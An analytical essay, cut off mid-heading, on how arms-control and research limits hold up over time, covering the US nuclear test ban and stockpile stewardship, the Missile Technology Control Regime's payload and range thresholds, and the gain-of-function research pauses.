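O'Leary remained unconvinced. Von Hippel remembers that Al Narath, director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, then said in effect that the laboratories "could see it your way" if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. This is one man's memory 26 years later, and von Hippel had argued against the tests, but his account fits what the government did next.

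Clinton sided with O'Leary against his secretaries of defence and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the autumn Robert Bell, of the National Security Council staff, was requiring budget officials to provide at least $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme, which the laboratories could spend largely as they chose. Each director named the facilities his laboratory would need for him to support a treaty. The most expensive was Livermore's laser, the National Ignition Facility, at $3.5 billion. Some officials had considered Livermore redundant after the Cold War, so the laser also helped the laboratory survive.

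The government could probably have stopped the 15 tests without this money, since the president and large majorities in Congress wanted a ban. The laboratories' support mattered more for the treaty, which would need 67 votes in the Senate.

### How small a test would be useful

When negotiations on the treaty began in 1994, the nuclear powers disagreed about which tests a "comprehensive" ban should still allow. A 1995 newsletter from IEER, an American research group, listed their positions. The United States wanted to allow "hydronuclear" tests, which have a tiny nuclear yield, up to a limit equivalent to four pounds of TNT. Russia wanted a limit of a few tens of tons, and France several hundred. China said it could accept zero, but wanted several hundred tons if there were any exceptions. Britain tested in Nevada, so it depended on the American decision.

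China objected to very low limits because it thought they would let the superpowers design new weapons more easily than other countries could. This concern was reasonable, because a laboratory that can compare a tiny explosion with a thousand past tests can learn more from it than a laboratory with only a few dozen.

In August 1995 a panel from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reported on what small tests would do for American warheads. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, judged the existing weapons safe and reliable, and found that the smallest tests would add little:

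| Yield | What a test could show |
| --- | --- |
| Under 4 pounds | At best, that an accidental detonation would not cause a nuclear explosion. Designers would have to change the primary so much that the test would reveal little about its performance. |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the chain reaction before boosting, which could be a misleading guide to performance. |
| About 500 tons | Whether boosting begins. Designers could then estimate the full yield of the primary with some confidence. |
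| Over 10 kilotons | Whether the primary works at full power and sets off the second stage. |

Tests of 500 tons were therefore the smallest that would help much with reliability. But the United States would have to keep doing them, because a test in 1998 could not show whether a part manufactured in 2020 would work. The panel concluded that a permanent allowance of 500 tons would turn the comprehensive ban into a threshold treaty.

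Drell and colleagues preferred to increase each weapon's performance margin, the gap between the lowest yield that designers expect from the primary and the lowest yield that will set off the second stage. The real yields are secret, but suppose designers expect at least 6 kilotons from the primary and the second stage needs 5. If ageing lowers the primary's yield by 1.5 kilotons, the weapon fails. If engineers have already raised the primary's minimum to 7 kilotons by adding boost gas, the weapon still works. According to von Hippel, the laboratories later added gas.

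The panel assumed, however, that the United States would not develop new warhead designs. Its findings are good evidence that the country could maintain its existing weapons, but they do not establish that it could build new ones without testing.

### Zero yield and the six safeguards

Clinton announced on 11 August 1995 that the United States would seek a ban at zero yield, the day after France indicated that it would do the same. Bell explained in the White House's *Press Briefing by Special Assistant to the President for Defense Policy* (1995) that all the agencies agreed the country would not need tests once stewardship was fully running, in about ten years. The Pentagon was worried about the years before that, and wanted the right to test a repair at up to 500 tons if engineers found a fault so serious that they had to rebuild an indispensable weapon.

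Officials thought other countries were very unlikely to accept this. Clinton instead said he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and test if such a fault appeared, under a standard clause that lets a state leave to protect its supreme national interests. The Independent reported that he had overruled the Pentagon, while Bell insisted that nobody had been overruled. Bell had reason to play down any disagreement, but withdrawal did meet the Pentagon's concern. It may have met it better than a 500-ton limit, which would have forbidden the test of more than 10 kilotons that, according to the JASON panel, might be needed to certify such a repair.

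The promise was one of six safeguards that Clinton attached to American support for the treaty. International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* gives the full text. In summary, the United States would:

1. run a stockpile stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments;
2. keep modern laboratories that could attract and retain nuclear scientists;
3. maintain the basic ability to resume testing;
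4. improve its methods of detecting foreign tests;
5. gather intelligence on other countries' nuclear weapons;
6. be prepared to withdraw and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a critical type of weapon.

The laboratory directors would advise on that certification, so they gained a regular say in whether the ban was still tolerable and a budget that depended on the government continuing to fund the alternative to testing.

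American officials also offered parts of that alternative to other countries. Bell confirmed that the United States had offered to share computer simulations with France. An October 1995 draft in the Clinton Library proposed unclassified work with Russia on keeping its stockpile safe and maintaining its scientists' skills, to begin only after the treaty was signed. Russia was still asking that summer to be allowed tests with yields of tens of tons, but it eventually accepted a limit of zero. It is unclear how much these offers contributed to that decision.

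### What the money bought

Los Alamos and Livermore bought some of the world's fastest computers to simulate an exploding warhead in ever finer detail. A simulation's accuracy depends on the physics in it, so the laboratories also needed experiments to check their results.

The National Ignition Facility fires 192 lasers at a pellet of frozen hydrogen a few millimetres across to reproduce some of the conditions inside a thermonuclear weapon. In December 2022 it reached its main goal of getting more energy from fusion than the lasers deliver. Los Alamos built a machine that takes X-ray images of an imploding mock primary from two angles. Senior laboratory officials told Pifer that such equipment had improved their understanding of some processes that nuclear tests had left unclear. They had an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible because a nuclear explosion destroys most of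 what a designer would like to examine.

In subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosives in tunnels at the Nevada test site. The government has been building an X-ray machine there, Scorpius, to photograph the plutonium as it implodes. The machine is part of an upgrade that is running late and that von Hippel (2020), in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*, estimated would cost more than a billion dollars.

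The results feed into an annual assessment, in which the directors of the three laboratories and the military commander of US nuclear forces report whether each type of weapon is still safe and reliable. According to Pifer, every assessment up to early 2024 found no technical reason to resume testing.

### Budgets then and now

| Fiscal year | Budget item | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996 | Stockpile stewardship and management | $3.6 billion |
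| 1999 (requested) | Stockpile stewardship | $4.5 billion |
| 2026 | Weapons Activities | $20.4 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | Weapons Activities | $27.4 billion |

The first figure comes from the Department of Energy and the second from testimony by Energy Secretary Federico Peña (1998). The other two come from the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The 2026 figure leaves out $3.9 billion that Congress had approved separately, most of which the NNSA planned to commit that year.

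Prices have roughly doubled since 1996, so the first budget would be between $7 billion and $8 billion in today's money. Spending is now almost three times that, while the number of operational warheads has fallen by about 80 per cent since the Cold War.

Not all of the increase is a cost of not testing. Research, assessment and subcritical experiments account for $3.3 billion of the 2026 budget, about a sixth of the total. New factories and equipment for making weapon parts account for $5.3 billion, and the government would have had to replace some of its old plants even if testing had continued. Von Hippel also blames mismanagement for part of the growth.

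### The Senate vote of 1999

The money did not secure ratification. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving supporters 19 votes short of the two-thirds majority they needed. Pifer gives the two usual explanations, which are that senators doubted the United States could detect cheating or keep its weapons reliable without tests.

Their second doubt had some basis. Officials had said in 1995 that stewardship would take about ten years, and the Senate was voting after four. Soon afterwards, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* reported that the programme's plans still lacked vital information and that its managers had unclear lines of authority. Only one of the nine weapon types had begun the refurbishment it would need to last without testing.

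Politics also mattered. Clinton's party had lost control of the Senate in 1994. In August 1995, a week before Clinton chose zero yield, senators voted 56 to 44 to fund the kind of tests a full ban would forbid, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which opposed the ban. Before the 1999 vote, Senator Jon Kyl quietly persuaded fellow Republicans to commit to opposing the treaty, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, kept the debate short. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted no. A finished stewardship programme would have removed one of their better arguments, but it probably would not have won the treaty the 19 more votes it needed.

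George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, later said that a senator might have been right to vote against the treaty in 1999 and right to vote for it by 2013, because so much had changed.

### How well the warheads have aged

Later reviews have mostly supported Shultz's view. In 2009 a JASON panel found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had made it riskier to certify the warheads then deployed. According to the summary quoted in *JASON LEP Study* (Lewis 2009), the government had changed the military requirements for some warheads to keep them certified, because scientists now understood their original performance better. The panel worried more about losing skilled staff, one of the laboratories' original fears.

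The pits have held up well too. Decaying plutonium atoms damage the surrounding metal, though the metal partly repairs itself. In 2006 JASON concluded that most types of primary would last at least 100 years. According to Spaulding and Asplund's *The U.S. government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026), the pits now in the stockpile are roughly 37 to 48 years old. If the 2006 estimate is right, most of the oldest should last until at least the late 2070s.

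The latest study, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is a little less reassuring. Since 2010, according to its public summary, scientists have begun to see some effects of ageing. The panel found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes do not cast doubt on present performance. But the summary gives no new estimate of how long the pits will last, and the government has withheld the full report. The panel wants subcritical experiments with the delayed Nevada equipment to begin before 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest.

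JASON also recommends restoring the ability to make new pits, in case the old ones develop problems. Congress has gone further and required capacity for 80 pits a year. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, reports a provisional estimate of $25 billion for one of the two factories. The evidence on ageing supports keeping a small production line ready but gives little reason to hurry.

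None of these findings proves that every warhead would work, and they come from the weapons laboratories or from panels that rely on the laboratories' data. But the laboratories would gain influence and probably money from a return to testing, which makes their repeated statements that they do not need it somewhat more credible.

### Was the price too high?

Supporters of the bargain can point to how widely the government accepted it. In 1993 three of the government's most senior officials opposed O'Leary's recommendation to end testing. Two years later, by Bell's account, every national security agency recommended zero yield. Stewardship is one reason no administration since has conducted a nuclear test. Politicians who propose to resume testing, as President Trump has, cannot cite a finding by the laboratories that the weapons need it.

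Critics think the government paid for much more than maintenance. The Los Alamos Study Group (1998), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, wrote that the programme's growth came from "a political bargain", not any real requirement. It calculated that the budget had already passed the Cold War average for similar work. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, objected that stewardship could include designing and making completely new weapons.

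That objection has become stronger. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) includes plans for a new submarine missile warhead, the W93, as well as for maintaining older warheads. A private fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque is meant to show whether new designs will have the desired effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026).

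Still, the ban limits what designers can do. Pifer notes that the W93 draws on designs and parts from past tests, so the United States can certify it without a new test. Doing the same for a radically different weapon would be much riskier. The Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role* says that new designs are harder to develop without tests, "although not impossible".

India objected during the negotiations that a ban on explosions alone would let countries with advanced laboratories keep improving their weapons. It was right that the ban would be unequal, because simulations depend on data from past explosions. In 1996 the United States had more than 1,000 tests to draw on and India had one, a difference that money could not make up. But India's preferred solution, a treaty that also covered laboratory work on weapons, would have been very hard to verify, because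 scientists use fast computers and large lasers for many other purposes. It would also have ended the programme that made the ban acceptable in Washington.

Testing helped designers develop new weapons, which supporters of the ban wanted to stop. It also gave governments confidence in their old weapons, and the nuclear powers were not willing to lose that confidence. The bargain was possible because stewardship offered another way to maintain it. A full ban on some other activity may need a similar substitute if powerful people depend on that activity for something they will not give up, and a bargain with AI companies would raise the same problem. The substitute also tends to preserve the skills a country would need to break the ban. In the American case that was deliberate, since the third safeguard requires the government to remain able to test.

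### What counts as zero

The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, so much depends on how governments interpret "zero", which still allows some atoms to split. In a chain reaction, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. If each atom leads on average to 0.9 more, the reaction dies out after about ten atoms in total. If each leads to 1.1 more, the hundredth round alone splits nearly 14,000, and the number keeps growing. Under the American interpretation, plutonium experiments are legal below an average of one and illegal above it.

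In one sense, then, even this comprehensive ban contains a threshold. But physics determines that threshold, so negotiators had less reason to haggle over it than over a limit of four pounds or 500 tons.

The line also permits laser fusion in a laboratory, in the view of the United States, which does not count it as a nuclear explosion. The fusion experiment of December 2022 released about three megajoules, as much energy as 1.7 pounds of TNT. That is within the range of the four-pound tests that the United States gave up in 1995. A limit based only on energy would have treated the experiment and those tests alike.

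From a distance, a nuclear experiment just above the zero-yield limit looks much like one just below it. In May 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was "probably" not observing that limit, and the agency soon dropped the "probably". The Russian foreign minister called the charge "a crude provocation" (Kimball, 2019, *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*).

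Inspectors could settle such arguments by counting neutrons with instruments placed beside the experiment, and the 1995 JASON panel thought they could do so without learning how the other side's bombs work. In 2023 the head of the NNSA said the United States was considering letting other countries observe activities at its Nevada site if they allowed the same at theirs. Neither Russia nor China had taken up the idea by the end of that year.

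## Do numerical limits last? The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime still uses the two numbers its founders chose in the 1980s, a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres, but they now restrain exports much less than they once did. Exporters learned to build missiles that stay just under the limits, members disagreed about how to measure range, and the United States has largely stopped treating large drones as missiles. Some of this was a sensible response to new technology, but some came from a wish to sell what competitors were already selling.

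### How the regime works

In 1982 President Reagan ordered his government to hinder the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The United States took the idea to its G7 partners, and the seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987. It now has 35 members. Each promises to apply common guidelines through its own export laws, and the regime has no way to punish a member that does not.

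The guidelines sort exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as rocket stages. Members apply a "strong presumption" against selling these, whatever the buyer's purpose, but may approve a sale on rare occasions. They have agreed never to export factories for making Category I items. Category II covers less capable systems and parts with civilian uses, which governments judge case by case. Under a "no undercut" policy, if one member refuses to sell an item, the others agree to refuse it too.

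Crossing the threshold therefore makes the review much stricter, but it does not make a sale illegal.

### Where the two numbers came from

A Pentagon working group proposed both numbers on 3 June 1983, according to a history by Richard Speier quoted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. A specialist at the Livermore weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group chose 500 kilograms, near the bottom of that range.

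To set the range limit, the group looked at Korea, the smallest region where it expected nuclear-capable missiles to spread. Either side would want to keep its launchers well behind the front line and still hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 kilometres.

These numbers had a better technical basis than the politically negotiated 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. But they depended on a forecast that the danger would be a heavy first-generation nuclear bomb on a missile like the Soviet Scud. A lighter bomb would make the payload limit too high. If countries began buying long-range missiles mainly to deliver ordinary explosives accurately, the limits would cover many weapons unrelated to nuclear ambitions.

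### Trading payload for range

A missile with a lighter warhead flies farther, because the same fuel accelerates it to a higher speed. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), the regime's official list of controlled items, therefore tells governments to account for this trade-off by working out how far a missile could carry 500 kilograms, even if the seller advertises it with a heavier warhead.

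China's M-11 shows how much difference this can make. CSIS's *DF-11* gives it a launch weight of 3,800 kilograms, a payload of 500 to 800 kilograms and a range of 280 to 300 kilometres. Suppose it carries 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, which is below the range limit. Two formulas give a rough idea of what it could do with 500:

- Range = v² / g, where v is the missile's speed when its fuel runs out and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared.
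- v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁), where u is the speed of the exhaust, ln is the natural logarithm, and m₀ and m₁ are the missile's mass before and after it burns its fuel.

To fly 280 kilometres, the missile has to reach about 1,660 metres per second. With an exhaust speed of 2,400 metres per second, which is typical of solid fuel, it must burn 1,900 kilograms of fuel, half its launch weight.

With a 500-kilogram warhead instead, the missile starts at 3,500 kilograms and ends at 1,600, so its final speed is 2,400 × ln(3,500 / 1,600), or about 1,880 metres per second. Its range is then about 360 kilometres, well over the limit, with the same engine and fuel. The formulas ignore air resistance and the speed lost to gravity while the engine burns, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a fuller calculation would also show a substantial gain in range.

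The M-11 caused a dispute between the United States and China in the early 1990s. China had agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines without becoming a member. The State Department investigated reports that China had delivered 24 of the missiles to Pakistan, in apparent violation of that promise, according to *Suspected Chinese missile sale overshadows US trade visit*, an article in Arms Control Today. Wolfsthal (1994) describes another scholar's argument that the two countries would have settled their differences over definitions if China had taken part in the original negotiations. That may be too hopeful, since France and Britain took part and later had a similar dispute with the United States.

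### Missiles built to fit the limit

Several export missiles have stated ranges just under 300 kilometres. The table compares three of them with longer-range versions or outside estimates. The figures for the M20, another Chinese missile, come from CSIS's *DF-12 / M20*. The figures for the Black Shaheen, a British-French cruise missile, come from Times Aerospace's *Hitting on missiles* and from an American estimate in Arms Control Wonk's *Storm Shadow, Saudi & the MTCR* (2011).

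| Export missile | Stated range | Stated payload | Longer range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-11 | 280–300 km | 500–800 kg | 500–600 km for China's DF-11A version |
| M20 | 280 km | 480 kg | Over 400 km for versions in Chinese service |
| Black Shaheen | 290 km | Under 500 kg | About 400 km, by the American estimate |

Naval designers did much the same under the tonnage limits of the 1920s. The pattern is partly good news, because exporters would not bother to stay under a limit that nobody cared about. A buyer with a 280-kilometre missile is also worse off than one with a 500-kilometre missile, unless it can easily extend the shorter missile's range to match.

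A missile built to stay under the range limit can sometimes be modified to exceed it. Russia and India gave their jointly built BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 kilometres. A Russian general, Anatoly Mazurkevich, said Moscow was not keen to sell it to other countries, partly because a buyer could easily extend its range. The regime's definition of range assumes a full load of fuel and ignores operational restrictions, so a seller cannot bring a missile under the limit merely by supplying less fuel or telling the buyer not to fly it too far. But fitting a smaller fuel tank does shorten the missile's range, until someone fits a larger one.

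Governments can consider how easily a buyer could modify a missile as well as how far it flies. Britain's defence ministry did so when GEC-Marconi wanted to offer its Centaur missile to the United Arab Emirates. Barrie, in an early Flight International report on the competition, wrote that the ministry rejected the first design because its range would be too easy to increase, and later approved a revised one. This approach covers missiles that meet a range limit but could easily be modified to exceed it, though other governments may disagree about which designs are too easy to modify.

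### The Black Shaheen dispute

The Emirates bought the Black Shaheen, a version of the missile Britain calls Storm Shadow. According to Times Aerospace, they ordered 600 in 1997. The United States objected that the missile exceeded the limits, while France and Britain said it met them.

The disagreement was partly about altitude. A cruise missile uses less fuel per kilometre at high altitude because the thinner air creates less resistance. In Arms Control Wonk, the missile specialist Jeffrey Lewis cites the analyst Dennis Gormley's explanation that France and Britain had calculated the range at sea level. France went ahead with the sale.

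In 2002 the members agreed to calculate range using "the most fuel-efficient flight profile". As with the Soviet nuclear tests, an agreed method could settle an argument about measurement, but it did not make the members equally willing to refuse sales. Lewis concluded from trade reports that Britain had agreed in late 2009 to sell Storm Shadow to Saudi Arabia as well, though neither government had confirmed it when he wrote.

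The United States was meanwhile withholding a shorter-range missile, the SLAM-ER, from the Saudis. A Saudi general told an American official that his air force found this hard to understand, according to a post on Arms Control Wonk (2012). The no-undercut policy probably did little to help, because it applies when members are asked for the same item, and the British missile was different. Boeing lost a possible sale because of American restraint, but Saudi Arabia still got a more powerful weapon.

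### South Korea's rising ceiling

The United States also limited the missiles its ally South Korea could build. The first agreement, in 1979, allowed a range of 180 kilometres with a 500-kilogram payload. According to CSIS, the two governments raised the range limit to 300 kilometres, the regime's threshold, in 1997 and to 800 kilometres in 2012. They revised the limits again in 2017 and abolished them in 2021.

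CSIS attributes these changes to military demand, since South Korea wanted to hit targets across North Korea and could increasingly build the missiles to do it. South Korea also had a good argument that the danger had changed, because North Korea's arsenal was growing. Lost sales do not explain the changes well, because the agreement restricted South Korea's own missiles.

The higher limits may not have made Korea safer. In *South Korea's Missile Arsenal Expands*, Lewis and Stein (2017) raised the possibility of a crisis like the one before the First World War, in which every side feels it has to strike first. Longer-range missiles may have helped deter North Korea while making such a crisis more dangerous.

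South Korea's missile limit lasted 42 years in some form, but the intervals between the changes CSIS lists shrank from 18 years to 15 and then 9. Once the allies had agreed to raise the limit for military reasons, South Korea could make the same argument again whenever the threat grew.

### How drones outgrew the category

The regime covers drones but not piloted aircraft. It does not apply to an F-16 fighter, which can carry far more than 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres. A Reaper drone is much slower but falls into Category I because it has no pilot on board.

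This made some sense in 1987, when it was easy to think of a large unmanned aircraft as a kind of cruise missile. It made less sense once armies used big drones mainly for surveillance and for strikes that a piloted aircraft could also carry out. The rule also covered blimps and high-altitude balloons. A limit on the computing power used to train AI could go out of date in the same way.

American officials first raised the issue with the other members in 2017. In March 2018 they proposed moving drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour into Category II, while leaving cruise missiles and faster combat drones in Category I. Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible, described the effort in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020). American diplomats revised the proposal repeatedly and took it to five meetings of technical experts and two full meetings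 of the regime. But every member has a veto, and some would not agree.

On 24 July 2020 the United States made the change on its own. Ford argued that this was consistent with the guidelines because a presumption, unlike a prohibition, can be overcome. He was right about the text, which leaves the final decision to each government. But a government that declares in advance that the presumption is overcome for a whole class of products has in effect rewritten the rule for itself. Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy* reports that close allies had explicitly asked the United States not to make the change.

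The Biden administration kept the policy and, in January 2025, made it easier to export Category I systems, including missiles, to partners with strong export controls. In September 2025 the second Trump administration said it would review requests for drones much as it reviews those for fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that this would allow the sale of more than 100 Reaper-type drones to Saudi Arabia.

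### The position in 2026

The regime still exists and its published threshold has not changed, but the United States has continued to loosen its own controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased restrictions on some civilian drones, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026). CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* describes an official shift towards promoting exports of space-launch technology that the regime covers, and traces that shift through the last three administrations.

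China, which sets its own thresholds for drone exports, announced a revision on 19 October. According to *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the government tightened controls on some riskier equipment and simplified exports of products now common in civilian use. The new rules cover drones that can spray large amounts of aerosol and so could spread a chemical or biological weapon.

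In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that the country's voluntary 2,000-kilometre limit on the range of its ballistic missiles no longer applied (24 Канал's *Іран скасував обмеження дальності балістичних ракет у 2000 км*, 2026). There was no evidence that Iran had deployed longer-range missiles. A state can easily abandon a limit it sets for itself, since no other government has to consent.

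### What the regime achieved

Before the thresholds weakened, they helped to restrain missile programmes. In a CSIS paper, Tom Karako credits the regime with raising the cost of such programmes, slowing them and helping to reverse a few. He says Scud-type programmes were stopped or cut back in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. His assessment is fairly persuasive because he favours looser rules for close allies, with a presumption of approval instead of a presumption of denial. Export controls were not the only cause. Iraq, for example, lost a war in 1991 and then had to admit United Nations weapons inspectors.

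Karako thinks the regime worked because the United States and its allies dominated the technology. That advantage has shrunk, and Iran and North Korea, once targets of the controls, now supply missiles to Russia. Ford wrote in 2020 that the worst missile proliferation had come from outside the regime, naming Iran, North Korea and Chinese companies. This suggests that members did restrain themselves, but that their restraint mattered less as other suppliers appeared.

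Members have strengthened the rules as well as weakened them. Chemical and biological warheads can fit on rockets far below the original threshold, so in 1993 members added a strong presumption against exporting missiles of any size if the seller's government judges that the buyer intends to use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Ozga 1994). In Kaplow's terms, this added a standard to a regime built around a rule. The standard does not go out of date when engineers build a lighter warhead, but it works only if governments can find out what buyers intend and are willing to act on what they find.

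### Adaptation or erosion?

Ford defended the 2020 change as adaptation, arguing that rules based on "fixed technological parameters" go out of date in a fast-moving field and that slow drones pose little threat as nuclear delivery systems. His view of the risk has some independent support. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that reports by the research organisation RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the danger that countries would turn drones into cruise missiles. Governments should change a numerical limit if it covers products that do not pose the danger it was written for.

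But Ford also argued that the rule shut members out of a growing market and left it to China and other sellers outside the regime. By 2025 this commercial argument had become more prominent. The State Department said its new policy would "advance U.S. competitiveness", and an unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become the leading drone supplier "instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) also quotes a note to Congress about "opening new markets".

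Ford connected the two arguments by saying that competition changes what a refusal to sell achieves. If a buyer can get a similar drone from China, an American refusal does not stop such drones from spreading, and the buyer may get one without the conditions on use that an American sale would carry. This is a serious argument, but it does not depend on the drone being safe, so an exporter could use it to justify selling almost any weapon once one rival had begun to sell it.

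Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that loosening the rules for drones could later help justify loosening them for conventionally armed missiles, because armies were increasingly using them. His warning has partly come true, and the exception for slow drones did not become a stable new limit. Karako's paper calls the drone changes welcome but insufficient and recommends the same treatment for missiles. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, credits American reforms since 2018 with helping to enable sales of Tomahawk cruise missiles to Japan, Australia and the Netherlands. Those sales may still have been wise, because the buyers are close allies facing better-armed rivals.

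The available data do not show how much of the loosening was erosion. In October, *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported figures on military drone exports from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. The United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of the total, which does not suggest that the American industry was losing its market to Turkey and China, but we can probably learn little from these figures about trade in drones above the threshold. Most of the American drones went to Ukraine, and as of September 2025 the United States had been withholding large drones from Ukraine.

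Turkey's success is also weak evidence that the threshold gave competitors an opening. Karako blames the regime for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones, not American ones, when Russia invaded in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so American companies could have offered a drone of that size without facing the strong presumption of denial.

Records of what happened after each refusal would be much more useful. Suppose the United States turned down 20 countries that asked for large drones, and 15 of them then bought similar ones from China. The refusals would have kept drones from only five countries. If the limit were lifted, those five might get drones too, but some of the other 15 might buy American ones and accept American conditions. If instead 15 of the 20 had gone without, the limit would have been working, and lifting it for the sake of sales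 would be erosion.

Evidence about risk would have to come from studying the drones themselves. If engineers repeatedly found that buyers could not turn a type of drone into a useful nuclear delivery system, governments would have good reason to exempt it even if no competitor made one. A government adapting to risk should commission such a study before it changes the rule, and be willing to tighten limits when a study finds a new danger, as the members did for chemical and biological weapons in 1993. A government mainly following the market will tend to loosen its rules after losing sales, and only for products that others already sell.

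Governments already have some of these records, because members of the regime tell one another when they refuse an export. Ford complained that members say little about when, if ever, they have considered the presumption overcome. If members published their refusals after, say, ten years, historians could trace what each refused buyer did next.

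## Can dangerous research be banned by definition? Gain-of-function experiments

Governments that want to stop dangerous biology experiments have to define them in words, because biology has no equivalent of a missile's payload or a bomb's yield. The US government has tried five definitions since 2014. Under one, reviewers saw only four projects in about seven years. Another was broad enough to halt research on tuberculosis, which experts do not usually regard as a pandemic threat. A written definition can identify the most dangerous experiments fairly reliably, but in less obvious cases someone still has to judge how much risk is too much.

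### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. These experiments would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or insert DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The group feared that the altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. No law backed the request, but biologists generally followed it.

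In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the halt with precautions matched to risk. Experiments that looked harmless needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene. Riskier ones needed sealed rooms or cabinets, and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants still advised against a few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines for its grant holders.

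NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen, but it kept a restriction that addresses one of the original worries. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), researchers with NIH funding need the director's approval before they deliberately transfer drug resistance to bacteria.

The 1974 halt had advantages that later ones lacked. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public grants, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique. The altered bacteria also turned out to be less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, so mistakes in the early rules did little harm.

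In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. The current guidelines apply to a technique, so a laboratory that grows a deadly but unmodified virus can fall outside them. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would cover any NIH-supported laboratory research that involves natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms or toxins and might endanger human health. It would also loosen the requirements for low-risk work. NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) lists experiments that a single member of a university's biosafety committee could approve, which the current guidelines do not allow. Laboratories would still need NIH's permission before first using weaker containment for the most dangerous microbes.

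Comments on the draft closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version. The draft keeps Asilomar's graduated approach but treats genetic modification as a poor indicator of danger.

### The ferret experiments and the pause of 2014

The modern dispute began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier's team engineered a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it acquired more. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5N1 gene into the virus that caused the 2009 flu pandemic.

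Both teams wanted to learn which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Critics replied that the experiments might cause the pandemic they were meant to help prevent, either by accident or because someone copied them.

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to the experiments to give governments time to discuss the problem. They extended it to a year and then ended it. This was a weak form of restraint, because the people who wanted to do the experiments also decided when the risk had become acceptable.

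The US government intervened after two laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria, which they believed were dead, to another laboratory, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. Neither accident involved gain-of-function research, but they made it harder to trust that even leading laboratories could contain an enhanced virus.

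When the funding pause on risky influenza, SARS and MERS experiments began that October, NIH identified 21 affected projects. Francis Collins, then its director, later said the agency had let ten of them continue under exceptions, five on influenza and five on MERS.

The MERS projects show why NIH needed exceptions. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so researchers who want to test a drug or vaccine in mice may first have to adapt the virus to infect them. This makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, so the pause covered the work even though its purpose was to protect people. The definition covered a good deal of research that officials did not want to stop, but the pause let NIH make case-by-case exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security.

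The pause also did less financial harm than its name suggests. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two flu projects that kept their grants but used the money for other research. This kept the laboratories running, much as stockpile stewardship kept weapon designers at work.

### Why P3CO reviewed only four projects

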